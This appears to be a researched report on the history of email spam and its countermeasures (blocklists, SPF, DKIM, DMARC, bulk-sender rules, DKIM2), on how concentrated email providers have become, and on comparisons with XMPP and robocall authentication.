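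Many internet providers also blocked home connections from sending mail directly to outside mail servers, which receive messages from one another on a numbered channel called port 25. A provider can block its home customers' access to that port on outside machines and make them send through its own server, where it can require a login and watch for sudden surges. In guidance for operators, Hutzler describes separating users' own sending from relaying as a way to clarify who is accountable, and says that it will not stop spam by itself. Spam had not stopped by 2009. In *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009) examined mail logs from an American university and a company in Tokyo, and estimated that 72 to 96 per cent of spam came from machines that were probably infected.

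### The fall and recovery after McColo

In 2008 servers at McColo, a hosting company in California, controlled many infected computers. McColo's two internet suppliers cut it off on 11 November after a *Washington Post* investigation. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* recorded a fall of about 60 per cent in attempts to deliver spam. Four days later McColo found another supplier for a few hours, and Spamhaus saw those computers sending spam again, which suggests the fall was not a coincidence.

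Reported declines in spam after the McColo shutdown ranged from 5 to 90 per cent, mostly because people measured at different stages of filtering. A provider whose blocklists already stopped spam from infected machines saw little change in the spam that remained. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that at a British provider with about 150,000 customers, the number of messages rejected by blocklist fell faster than spam as a whole. The provider had also rejected 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the shutdown, compared with about 50,000 a day afterwards.

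Spam began to rise again within two weeks and took four months to regain its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), which cites Google's figures. Mori and colleagues found that spam at a small research network had almost returned to its earlier volume by April 2009, while the Tokyo company was still receiving about half its former peak. Before the shutdown, the Srizbi botnet had sent 30 to 45 per cent of the company's spam. In March 2009 it sent 2 per cent, but the company's total had been rising since January, so other botnets were replacing it.

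### Content filters and the CAN-SPAM Act

A content filter examines the message itself. Early filters looked for particular words, and later ones, called Bayesian filters, learned from examples of wanted and unwanted mail. For example, if a word appears in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of other mail, finding it multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 20. The filter combines many such clues into one score. At Clayton's British provider, checks that needed less computing stopped between 32 and 56 per cent of detected spam before McColo's shutdown, and the content filter caught the rest. This is good evidence that the provider needed both, though the figures exclude undetected spam and wanted mail that the filter blocked. Lopp says that early filters blocked a lot of wanted mail.

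The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 had less visible results. Lopp says it made forging a "From" line a misdemeanour and required advertisers to let people opt out, but left unsolicited advertising legal. Lopp found only a couple of dozen prosecutions of spammers in the following two decades. According to Lopp's unsourced figures, spam passed 80 per cent of all email in the mid-2000s and peaked at 89 per cent in 2010. The law may have improved the conduct of American companies that wanted to obey it, but it had little power over people like McColo's operators, whom Spamhaus placed in Moscow.

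### Open relays in 2013

Open relays never quite disappeared, but by 2013 they were a far smaller problem than in 2002. An estimated 200,000 or more were active in 2002, while Spamhaus added about 4,000 to its main blocklist over 2012 and 2013. The first figure estimates how many relays were open at one time, and the second counts new listings over two years, so they aren't directly comparable. Spamhaus also admitted to missing some relays. It thought spammers were finding at least 10 to 20 new ones a day, or at least 7,300 to 14,600 over two years.

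Security equipment created most of the new relays. A company put a firewall or filtering device in front of a correctly configured mail server, and the device passed on strangers' messages from its own internal address. The server trusted internal addresses, so it sent the messages anywhere the strangers wanted. An agent that passes strangers' requests to other agents under its own credentials could create the same fault. Some administrators had opened their servers on purpose, for a test or a move to new equipment, often believing that spammers no longer looked for open relays. Spammers usually found these servers within days, sometimes within hours.

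## How email authentication works and what it left unsolved

Blocklists mostly judged mail by the network address that delivered it, and infected home computers gave spammers a steady supply of new addresses. A domain name is a more stable identifier because its owner can keep it while changing servers, but SMTP let anyone put someone else's domain in a message. Engineers added SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three checks that let a receiver find out whether a domain's owner authorised its use.

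### One message and three checks

Suppose Alice runs a bakery with the domain `bakery.example` and writes to Bob from `alice@bakery.example`. That address appears twice, once as the return address, where servers send failure notices, and once in the "From" line that Bob sees. Her provider's server delivers the message from the network address 198.51.100.7.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) deals with which machines may send. Alice's provider publishes a line for her domain in the domain name system:

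`v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.7 -all`

The middle part authorises her server, and `-all` marks every other machine as unauthorised. Bob's server takes the domain from the return address, looks up this line and checks whether it authorises the machine that has connected. It does, so the message passes. But SPF does not check the "From" line that Bob sees, so an impostor could use a return address at their own domain, pass SPF for that domain, and still put Alice's address in the "From" line.

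DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) protects a message's contents. Alice's server condenses the body and certain headers, such as "From" and the subject, into short codes called hashes, and signs them with a secret key. It attaches the signature, the signing domain (`d=bakery.example`) and the name of the key (`s=spring`). Bob's server fetches the matching public key from `spring._domainkey.bakery.example`, recomputes the hashes and verifies the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed a word on the way. DKIM alone does not prevent a forged "From" line either, because an impostor can sign the message with their own domain.

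DMARC ties both checks to the "From" line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current rules. Bob's server takes the domain from the "From" line and checks whether SPF or DKIM has passed for a matching domain. Under relaxed matching, which nearly all domain owners find sufficient, the two domains need only belong to the same organisation, so a signature from `mail.bakery.example` would match `bakery.example`. Under strict matching, they must be identical.

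Alice's provider publishes a DMARC record at `_dmarc.bakery.example`:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bakery.example`

The `p` value is the owner's preference for mail that fails. It can be `none` (no preference), `quarantine` (treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder) or `reject`. Bob's server may follow or ignore this preference. Receivers send regular summaries to the `rua` address, which help Alice's provider spot impostors and any legitimate services it forgot to authorise.

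| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's server delivers to Bob directly | Passes for Alice's domain | Passes for Alice's domain | Passes |
| An impostor puts Alice's address in the "From" line | Passes for the impostor's domain | Passes for the impostor's domain | Fails |
| A forwarding service passes Alice's message to Bob | Fails | Passes for Alice's domain | Passes |
| A mailing list adds a footer to Alice's message | Passes for the list's domain | Fails | Fails |
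| A spammer writes under its own domain | Passes for the spammer's domain | Passes for the spammer's domain | Passes |

### Honest mail that fails

In the forwarding case, Bob has given Alice an address at his old university, which forwards everything to his real mailbox. The university's server makes the final connection, but the return address is still at the bakery's domain. The bakery never authorised the university's server to send its mail, so SPF fails when Bob's server checks it. The signature is still valid because the university changed nothing that Alice's server had signed.

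Without a signature, Alice's message would fail DMARC, and Bob might never see it. Herr and Levine therefore require any domain with a reject policy to sign its mail. Signing may not be enough if the SPF record ends in `-all`, because some servers refuse a message as soon as SPF fails, before they receive the signature.

Mailing lists cause more trouble. Suppose Alice posts to a bakers' list that Carol subscribes to. The list's server puts its own return address on every copy to collect failure notices. SPF then passes for the list's domain, which does not match the bakery's domain in the "From" line. The server also adds "[bakers]" to the subject and unsubscribe instructions at the bottom, which invalidates Alice's signature. The list can sign the new version, but only with its own domain. Carol's server therefore receives a message that names Alice's domain without valid proof from that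 domain, much like a message from an impostor.

### Yahoo's reject policy

DMARC worked well for companies that sent mail straight to their customers. In April 2014 Yahoo became the first major email provider to publish a reject policy for its own users' addresses, according to a post by its executive Jeff Bonforte quoted in Bird's *Yahoo's bold move changing DMARC policy from report to reject*. According to *Yahoo to expand use of strict DMARC policy* (DMARC.org, 2015), attackers had collected data on who knew whom and were sending fraudulent mail to millions of people, posing as acquaintances with Yahoo accounts. A Yahoo executive wrote that these attempts "were nearly stopped in their tracks" overnight. Yahoo had an interest in saying so, but AOL adopted the same policy later that month, which suggests it worked.

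Levine noticed the change when a member of a church mailing list posted from a yahoo.com address, and Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself refused the list's copies. Levine's *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014) explains that this also harmed people without Yahoo accounts. List software treats repeated refusals as a sign that a subscriber's address has stopped working, so it could remove a Gmail user because someone else had posted from Yahoo.

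The large providers refused mail from Levine's mailing lists, although the lists had run for years without spam and had set up SPF and DKIM correctly. Some engineers had expected the providers to recognise mailing lists and make exceptions for them.

Other list operators had the same problem. Simes (2014), in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, confirmed it on several lists and began holding posts from Yahoo addresses for approval. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source projects, reported in *DMARC filtering on lists that munge messages* that about half its lists altered messages in ways that conflicted with Yahoo's policy. A Yahoo spokesperson, quoted in MarTech's *Email Senders Stymied By Yahoo's Adoption Of Anti-Spoofing Measure*, called the change an experiment that might cause problems for "a small percentage of our users". That may have been accurate, but it left out subscribers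 at other providers.

List operators eventually gave in to DMARC, and Herr and Levine report that all mailing-list software now changes the "From" line to match the list's domain. Some lists show only their own address, while others turn `bob@example.com` into something like `bob=example.com@user.somelist.example`. DMARC then passes, but it verifies only the list's domain, so a subscriber's server has no proof of who wrote the message.

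Yahoo's policy was a published request, and it forced this change only because several other large providers honoured it. The 2026 standard forbids receivers from rejecting mail solely because of a reject policy, and advises against such policies for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. Herr and Levine admit in the standard that few receivers make allowances for forwarded or list mail, and that the advice is unlikely to change this.

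### Why spammers can pass

A spammer can register a domain, publish an SPF record for it, sign every message and pass DMARC. As Herr and Levine stress, a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use.

DMARC also does not stop several kinds of impersonation. A fraudster may register a domain that looks like Alice's, or put "Alice's Bakery" in the display name beside an unrelated address. DMARC checks only the domain, so the provider has to stop one customer from posing as another. If an attacker takes over Alice's account, the attacker's mail passes because it comes from her provider's server.

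Spammers can also exploit somebody else's signature. In a replay attack, a spammer gets a reputable provider to sign one message, for example by opening an account there and emailing an address the spammer controls. The spammer then sends copies of the signed message to many people from other machines. Each unaltered copy still passes DKIM, because DKIM does not tie a signature to a particular delivery.

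Authentication was most useful as a basis for reputation. A receiver can safely count a message that passes DMARC towards the reputation of the domain in its "From" line. Herr and Levine say that a message that fails should not affect that reputation, because an impostor may have sent it. Receivers already judged network addresses, but authentication let them attach reputation to a domain name, which its owner could keep when moving to another server and outsiders could not easily damage.

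### How receivers judge a sender

The factors Microsoft uses to score senders include their network address, domain, authentication, complaints, message content and the accuracy of their address lists. Microsoft's *Improve your spam reputation* lists the complaint rate as one of the main things that lower a sender's reputation. Complaints come from recipients who report messages as junk, so a receiver's users supply much of the evidence and the receiver does not have to judge every message itself.

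Google's *Email sender guidelines* say that senders should keep their complaint rate below 0.1 per cent and never let it reach 0.3 per cent. A company that sends 5,000 messages in a day reaches the lower figure with five complaints and the higher one with 15. If a club sends 200 messages, a single complaint is 0.5 per cent, so a small sender's daily rate may reveal little about its conduct.

Gmail also tracks volume and sets quotas for each domain and each network address. Customers of an email service often share an address, along with its reputation and quota. If they use up the quota, every domain sending from that address has to stop. Google advises new senders to start with a few messages to people likely to want them and increase volume slowly. Even an established sender that suddenly doubles its volume may face limits.

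Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a domain as new by its sending history: it is new if it has not sent more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts since 1 January 2024. A domain registered in 2005 that has never sent bulk mail therefore counts as new. Google enforces its bulk-mail rules on new domains more quickly than on established ones.

Microsoft acknowledges that network addresses with no sending history are more likely to have delivery problems. It says a new address can reach full volume within a couple of weeks if complaints stay low, and sooner if it belongs to an authenticated domain with a good reputation, some of which it inherits. A large company adding a server therefore has an easier start than a new company with its first one. One operator in the mailing-list thread *microsoft mail contact* says Microsoft slows mail from every new address until it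 has seen what the address sends.

Some new senders get stuck without a reputation. In a comment on an announcement by Microsoft (2025), a sender with working SPF, DKIM and DMARC complained that messages still weren't reaching inboxes, which kept the sender from building the reputation needed to reach them. This is one person's account, and the sender may have had another problem, but it illustrates the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

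Receivers have good reason to be slow to trust new domains. If a disposable domain can send only a few messages before receivers judge it, the spammer pays more per message. The same limit delays mail from honest newcomers.

### Rules for bulk senders

Google began requiring some form of authentication from everyone who wrote to Gmail in 2022. It announced stricter rules for bulk senders in October 2023, and they took effect on 1 February 2024. A bulk sender is anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, and Google counts messages from a domain and its subdomains together. A sender who reaches that volume once is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

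Bulk senders must set up SPF and DKIM, and must publish a DMARC record, although its policy may be `none`. The domain verified by SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the "From" line, except on forwarded and mailing-list messages. Marketing mail must let recipients unsubscribe with one click, and senders must act on these requests within two days. Senders must also keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3 per cent.

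Google may delay, reject or send to spam any bulk mail that fails the authentication rules. A sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3 per cent cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that figure for seven consecutive days. In November 2025 Google tightened enforcement and warned of more rejections.

Yahoo introduced similar requirements in 2024. Its product director, Marcel Becker, endorsed the changes in Google's announcement, Kumaran's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023). Yahoo did not adopt Google's threshold of 5,000. According to Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, Becker says any organisation regularly sending mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender.

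Microsoft announced its version on 2 April 2025 for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. From 5 May, domains that sent more than 5,000 messages a day had to pass SPF and DKIM, and at least one of the two had to match the "From" line. Microsoft's *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*, as first published, said that failing mail would go to the junk folder and that Microsoft would start rejecting it later. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* says that Microsoft decided at the end of April to reject failing messages instead, to avoid confusion over why they were in the junk folder. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step, while its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* tells senders that Microsoft rejected their message.

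Google and Microsoft made authentication binding, which the engineers' specifications could not do. DMARC's 2015 specification was only an informational document, as SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* points out, and even the 2026 standard lets the receiver decide how to handle every message. Google could require DMARC in 2024 because businesses needed to reach Gmail users. Microsoft requires high-volume mail to pass authentication even if the sender's DMARC policy is `none`, and according to its announcement, recipients cannot exempt a sender by adding it to a safe list.

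The rules may also block legitimate mail. A commenter on Microsoft's announcement, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, had used a forwarding address for more than 20 years and stopped receiving the verification emails needed to use some event tickets. The commenter blamed the new rules but could not confirm this, though forwarding is known to make legitimate mail fail authentication.

The reported effects are large, though they mostly measure authentication. Kumaran says Gmail users received 75 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages after the 2022 requirement. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's figures for the 2024 rules. Gmail users were sent 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion over the year, and 50 per cent more bulk senders followed good security practices. If the 65 per cent and 265 billion figures cover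 the same mail, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived in 2024.

Unauthenticated mail can fall without spam falling, because some senders will have kept sending the same messages and added a signature. Kumaran also says that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, so the drop of 265 billion equals about 18 days of blocked mail. Microsoft told senders in its announcement, "No system eliminates spam entirely."

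### DMARC's revision and DKIM2 in late 2026

DMARC became a proposed standard, a formal stage in the internet's standards process, in May 2026. The new version replaces the 2015 document and keeps the basic method. The DMARC working group discussed dropping SPF from DMARC but could not agree. Many domain owners authorise very large ranges of machines in their SPF records, which makes passing an SPF check less informative.

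The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), an earlier attempt to repair mailing lists, has largely failed. Under ARC, a forwarder or list records whether a message passed authentication on arrival and signs that record. The final receiver can then accept the message if it trusts the forwarder. Microsoft still recommended ARC in its 2025 announcement, but Herr and Levine report that neither ARC nor any rival has become widely used. In April 2026, Adams and Levine proposed retiring it in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*.

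The intended successor is DKIM2, described in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), who work for Yahoo, Google and the smaller provider Fastmail. Every server that forwards a message would add its own signature, and a server that changes the message would also attach instructions for undoing the change. In the bakers' list example, Carol's server would use those instructions to remove the footer and restore the subject, then verify Alice's original signature. It could also identify exactly what the list had added.

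Each signature covers the return address and recipients used at that stage, which helps against replay attacks. If a spammer resends a signed message to a million strangers, the strangers' addresses will not match the recorded ones. The spammer could sign the copies as a forwarder, but that would attach a domain that receivers could judge. Carol's server would need a reputation for the mailing list as well as for Alice, because a verified record of a change does not show whether the change is harmless.

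DKIM2 remains a draft. PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* reported in August 2026 that no mailbox provider had deployed it and that the draft could still change substantially. Clayton and colleagues published its ninth revision on 1 November 2026.

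## How concentrated email became and whether spam caused it

Google and Microsoft could make authentication compulsory because few senders could do without reaching their users. Their share of email depends on whether it is measured by the domains they receive mail for, the mailboxes they host or the messages they carry. Counting domains gives a bakery with one mailbox the same weight as a university with 50,000. Most researchers count domains anyway, because anyone can look up the MX record that names the machine receiving a domain's mail.

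### Domains served

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) followed three groups of domains up to June 2021: 93,538 popular domains that had stayed on Alexa's list of the million most visited websites for four years, 580,537 randomly chosen .com domains, and 3,496 .gov domains, which American government bodies use.

A domain's MX record can suggest that a company runs its own mail server when another company runs it. The record for gsipartners.com names a machine within that domain, but the machine has one of Google's network addresses, uses the name mx.google.com in its connection greeting and presents Google's security certificate. Liu and colleagues therefore identified a provider by its certificate where they could, then by the greeting, and used the MX record only as a last resort. In a test on 1,200 domains they had labelled by hand, the method missed 21. MX records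 alone identified the provider correctly for only about 40 per cent of one sample of .com domains.

The five largest companies' combined share of the popular domains rose from 40.1 per cent in 2017 to 49.0 per cent in 2021. The share of these domains that ran their own servers fell from 11.7 to 7.9 per cent. More than a quarter of the domains that gave up their own servers went to Google or Microsoft, more than went to the rest of the hundred largest providers combined.

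Among the random .com domains, by contrast, the web-hosting company GoDaddy received mail for 29.0 per cent, about three times Google's share. Only 0.3 per cent of the domains ran their own servers. Most of these domains belong to small sites, whose owners often use the email service that comes with their web hosting. But GoDaddy's share was falling, while Google's and Microsoft's were growing.

*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) gives the newest count. Berezin, who works for a marketing company, classifies about 659,000 popular domains every day by comparing their MX records with some 310 known patterns. On 18 July 2026, Google and Microsoft together received mail for 38.6 per cent of them. The next-largest company Berezin could identify, the email-filtering firm Proofpoint, had 1.9 per cent.

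Berezin compares this with Ruohonen's *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020), which found that about 24 per cent of popular domains had at least one MX record at Google or Microsoft. The difference would mean a rise of roughly two percentage points a year. But Liu and colleagues had already put the two companies' combined share at 39.3 per cent in 2021, using domains that had stayed popular for years and a method that also detected hidden customers. The three figures come from different samples and methods, so they do not establish a trend.

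Berezin's own series is better evidence of change. The share of domains with their own mail server fell from 44.6 per cent in 2016 to 22.4 per cent in 2026. Both figures are probably too high, because a domain can look independent when its provider's server carries the domain's own name. Berezin also changed the list of popular domains in 2022, which may explain some of the fall but probably not all of it.

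### Mailboxes held and messages carried

An MX record shows only where mail arrives. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities that moved to cloud companies, points out that a university may store its mail somewhere else. Proofpoint, for example, filters a customer's mail, then forwards it to the customer's own servers or to another provider.

Figures for mailboxes are much less reliable, because providers rarely publish them. In TechRadar's undated survey, *Most people use Gmail but don't know how full their inbox is*, 59 per cent of respondents used Gmail and the top four services accounted for almost 95 per cent. Lopp claims that five companies have over 90 per cent of email users, but gives no source. Both figures suggest that personal mailboxes are far more concentrated than domains.

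Toorop's *Who is "really" running email?* came closer to measuring traffic. A mail server normally looks up the recipient's MX record before delivering a message, so Toorop counted these lookups at Quad9, a public service that answers domain-name queries. More than half of the sampled lookups came from the Netherlands and Germany. For French domains, the local hosting company OVH served the most names, but Microsoft received the most lookups. Domains that handled their own mail accounted for 14.4 per cent of all lookups, almost as many as Microsoft. Lookups are still a rough proxy for traffic, since a server that caches the answer can send many messages after a single lookup.

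Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, studied the routes of actual emails. Each server that handles an email adds a line to its header, and these lines record the route. The researchers obtained the headers of 2.4 billion emails from May to November 2024 from Coremail, a Chinese provider that serves more than 20,000 organisations. They removed spam, messages that failed SPF, and messages without a complete record of at least one intermediate server between the sender's device and the server that made the final delivery. That left 105 million, or about 4 per cent.

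Microsoft's outlook.com handled 66.4 per cent of those messages. Li and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' market shares. A single company with the whole market would score 100 per cent, and ten equal companies would score 10 per cent. Intermediate servers scored 40 per cent, well above the researchers' 25 per cent threshold for high concentration. These figures are strong evidence about business mail that takes several steps to reach China, but they don't measure Microsoft's share of the world's email. Google appeared in only 0.6 per cent of the messages, probably because the method leaves out mail that a provider sends directly.

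| What the source counts | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Popular domains, 2021 (Liu and colleagues) | 28.5% | 10.8% |
| Random .com domains, 2021 (Liu and colleagues) | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| US government domains, 2021 (Liu and colleagues) | 9.6% | 32.1% |
| Popular domains, 2026 (Berezin) | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Lookups before delivery, mostly European (Toorop) | 11.1% | 14.6% |
| Multi-step messages to one Chinese provider, 2024 (Li and colleagues) | 0.6% | 66.4% |
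| Survey respondents' mailboxes, undated (TechRadar) | 59% | 19.7% |

For a shop that emails consumers, the mailbox figures matter most because they show how many customers it would lose if Google refused its mail. A company that emails other businesses depends more on Microsoft accepting its mail.

### How spam could have favoured large providers

Spam could have driven this concentration by making mail harder to filter and harder to send. Large providers receive more of each spam campaign, which helps them filter. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages at random to two billion mailboxes. A provider with 500 million of those mailboxes receives about 250,000 copies, and if one reader in a thousand complains, it gets 250 complaints. A server with 1,000 mailboxes has about a 40% chance of receiving even one copy.

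A small server can get this advantage by using a blocklist or paying a filtering company. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that 13 per cent of the 1,000 most popular domains used one of two such companies in 2021. An organisation can therefore get large-scale filtering without moving its mailboxes to Google or Microsoft, though it then depends on one of a few filtering firms. The growth of these firms suggests that spam is a real burden on organisations, but that it doesn't have to drive them to the two largest mailbox providers.

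Sending is harder to fix, because the recipient's provider decides whether to accept the message. Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that increasingly complex spam defences have made mail servers harder to run, which gives people a reason to hire someone else to do it. A small server also has "little recourse" when a large one rejects it.

*After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) describes such rejections in detail. Fenollosa began with a server at home, found that most receivers blocked home IP addresses, and moved it to a rented machine. He set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, enrolled in Google's and Microsoft's programmes for senders, tried new IP addresses and contacted blocklist operators. He says he had used one IP address for ten years without sending spam. Large providers still discarded his mail, often without telling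 him, and in September 2022 he moved his domain to one of them.

John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, blames consolidation partly on "anti-spammers". He writes in *Email reliability* (2024) that many organisations he knew gave up their servers because anti-spam groups kept blocking legitimate mail. EFF itself moved to Microsoft. A commenter on Berezin's article who runs a mail server for fewer than ten family domains reports that Google usually marks the server's mail as spam and that Hotmail claims the server is on a blocklist.

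These people had no reason to want a large provider, so their accounts are good evidence that spam defences drove some operators away, though poor evidence of how many left for that reason. Operators also cannot see why a receiver rejected their mail, and may be wrong about the reason. Hager and Petrlic provide some outside support for these accounts. They found that receivers temporarily refused mail that fully complied with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and that the authentication checks did not cause the errors.

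Large senders can pay people to deal with these problems. Lopp's former employer, a marketing company that eventually sent more than 100 million emails a day, hired full-time staff to maintain contacts at internet providers and blocklists. A family server has no such staff. Coinerella's *Don't host email yourself* (2026), by a developer whose product emails login codes, calls delivery a "reputation and relationship problem".

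Trust in large providers can also let abuse through. In the EchoSpoofing attacks, which Li and colleagues describe, Proofpoint's servers accepted mail from Microsoft's Office 365 addresses. Attackers sent forged messages through Microsoft, and Proofpoint relayed them as if they came from its own customers. From January 2024, the attackers sent an average of three million of these messages a day.

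### Reasons that have little to do with spam

Large providers' rejection of mail does not by itself explain why domains changed where they receive it. In an August 2026 discussion of Berezin's article on Hacker News, a technology forum, one former operator described solving all their delivery problems by sending mail through Amazon's email service while still running a server. Anyone whose only trouble is rejected mail can do the same without changing the MX record. Some owners may find it simpler to move everything at once, as Fenollosa did, but many of the others probably wanted something besides reliable delivery.

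Large email providers attracted users partly with free storage. Gmail opened in 2004 with a gigabyte per user, about 500 times what Hotmail then offered for free. Google and Microsoft later sold email to organisations together with calendars, shared documents and video meetings, so companies that bought the office software also got email hosting. Smartphones also drew people to the large providers, because people wanted the same mailbox on every device and Android phones usually came with Gmail installed.

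In Liu's sample, Microsoft served more than three times as many government domains as Google, while Google led by a similar margin among popular websites. Both companies filter spam, so a general need for filtering cannot explain this difference. Existing contracts for office software might explain it, although Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone why they chose their provider.

Differences between countries also point to causes other than spam. Google and Microsoft served 65 per cent of the Brazilian domains in Liu's popular sample, but had little presence in China. Most of Yandex's customers were in Russia and most of Tencent's were in China, perhaps because state security reviews kept American companies out. Li and colleagues' concentration index ranged from 16 per cent in Kazakhstan to 88 per cent in Peru. Spam reaches all of these countries, though their providers may not defend against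 it equally well.

Even without spam, running a mail server takes work, because someone has to make backups, replace failed disks and install security updates. According to *The Email Paradox* (2025), a talk at the Swiss technical university EPFL, attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange software to break into about 250,000 mail servers in 2021. Organisations ran Exchange themselves, and Liu and colleagues note that the attackers did not get into Microsoft's own Outlook service. The attack gave organisations a good reason to hand the job to a large provider, although a breach there would expose many more customers at once.

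The timing is harder to interpret. By Lopp's unsourced figures, spam fell from its 2010 peak to 75 per cent of email in 2011 and a little over half today, yet domains kept giving up their own servers throughout Berezin's series, which starts in 2016. Spam could still explain this, because the defences against it became stricter over the same period, and a small operator has to satisfy them whether or not spam is growing.

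### People who still run small servers

Several participants in the Hacker News discussion had run their own servers for 15 to 35 years with little trouble. One had recently moved to a new hosting company and had no problems, despite expecting its IP addresses to be unusable. This operator kept the same domains, and the domains' good record may have helped, as Microsoft says it can. Another had to deal with a delivery problem only once every three or four years.

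Others in the same discussion had constant problems. One had configured SPF, DKIM and DMARC, was on no public blocklist and had never sent bulk mail, but still had trouble with Outlook and Gmail. Coinerella suggests that the satisfied operators either built up a reputation over many years or haven't noticed that half their mail goes to spam folders. Some may not know, because a receiver doesn't have to tell the sender when it files a message as spam. But people who send personal mail usually find out when friends stop replying, so unnoticed filtering seems unlikely to explain all the good reports.

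Neither group is a random sample. People who gave up long ago have little reason to join a discussion about mail servers, and those with strong feelings have more reason than most. The satisfied operators do disprove Fenollosa's claim that nobody can reliably run an independent server. Their experience is weaker evidence about newcomers, because many of these operators started before the large providers became strict.

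Installing a server has since become easier. EPFL's talk recommends Stalwart, a free program that handles most of the necessary protocols with sensible default settings. Vadosware's *Self-Hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest*, a direct reply to Fenollosa, makes a similar point in its title. If installation were the main obstacle, better software should slow the move to large providers. Berezin's data show no slowdown. The share of independent servers fell by half a percentage point in the 30 days before the July 2026 count, although one month is too short to establish a trend.

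### Google Talk's departure from XMPP

An open network can also become concentrated because a large operator leaves it. Google Talk, a chat service launched in 2005, used the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP), which lets independent servers exchange messages much as mail servers do. From 2006, its users could chat with people on outside servers. In 2013, Google began replacing Talk with Hangouts, which did not connect to those servers, and people who used outside servers gradually lost contact with friends who used Google's service.

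Nottingham notes that many of the largest XMPP services do not exchange messages with outsiders, though without naming Google Talk. The protocol allows this exchange but does not require it, so an operator can use open software and still keep its users inside a single service. Nottingham adds that this can be attractive for reasons other than control, because a company that owns the whole network can add a feature at once, while independent operators have to agree on it first.

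Google Talk had some spam, and early in 2013 Google cited it as the reason for restricting contact requests from outside servers. The case therefore doesn't show what happens in a network entirely free of abuse. But an operator can restrict strangers' requests without cutting off existing contacts, and Hangouts cut off both. Commercial reasons were enough to explain that decision without assuming that spam forced it.

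Google could not have done the same with Gmail. An email address that reaches only other Gmail users would be nearly useless to a business, whereas many chat users mainly wanted to reach friends on the same service. Email therefore became concentrated while staying open, and much of XMPP's potential network split into closed services. Agent networks might stay open or split up too, depending on how much each operator needs to reach outsiders. Some retailers already refuse other companies' shopping agents.

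### Verified callers and American robocalls

The American telephone network offers a test of whether proof of identity stops abuse. Fraudsters who make robocalls (automated calls) often display a false number. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards that lets telephone companies verify the number. Congress called for its speedy adoption in 2019, and providers have been deploying it for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026).

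The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecommunications regulator, describes how call authentication works. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record with the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but cannot confirm that right, and a C means it can vouch for neither. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

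The telephone system controls identity more tightly than email does. Anyone with a domain can publish a DKIM key, but a telephone company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers, and a governing body sets the conditions for revoking it. If strong identity checks were enough to stop abuse, robocalls should have fallen sharply.

Americans received 29 billion robocalls in 2025, a four-year high, according to a count by the consumer group U.S. PIRG that a vendor's blog reported (ScamVerify, 2026). Telecompetitor cites the call-blocking company YouMail's figure of almost 4.9 billion for October 2024, up 6.5 per cent on a year earlier, which would be about 59 billion over a full year. U.S. PIRG's count probably leaves out wanted automated calls, such as appointment reminders, so the two figures shouldn't be combined.

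Complaints, by contrast, have fallen. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* says that the FCC received 906,622 informal complaints from 2020 to 2024, a significant decrease. Fewer people may have suffered serious harm, or more may have stopped answering unknown numbers and seen no point in complaining.

Robocalls continue partly because many of them carry no signature. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), the largest carriers signed 85 per cent of the traffic they exchanged in 2025, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller carriers. Many small carriers still use older equipment that cannot carry the signatures, which helps robocallers avoid being identified.

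But robocallers also get A grades. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that, among the ten companies that signed the most robocalls, 88.1 per cent of the calls they signed had an A. Some of these calls may have been legitimate, but an A does not identify a caller worth answering. A robocaller can lawfully rent a number and earn an A, just as a spammer can register a domain and pass DMARC. The FCC (2025) also says that robocallers have exploited the growing number of internet telephone companies with access to phone numbers.

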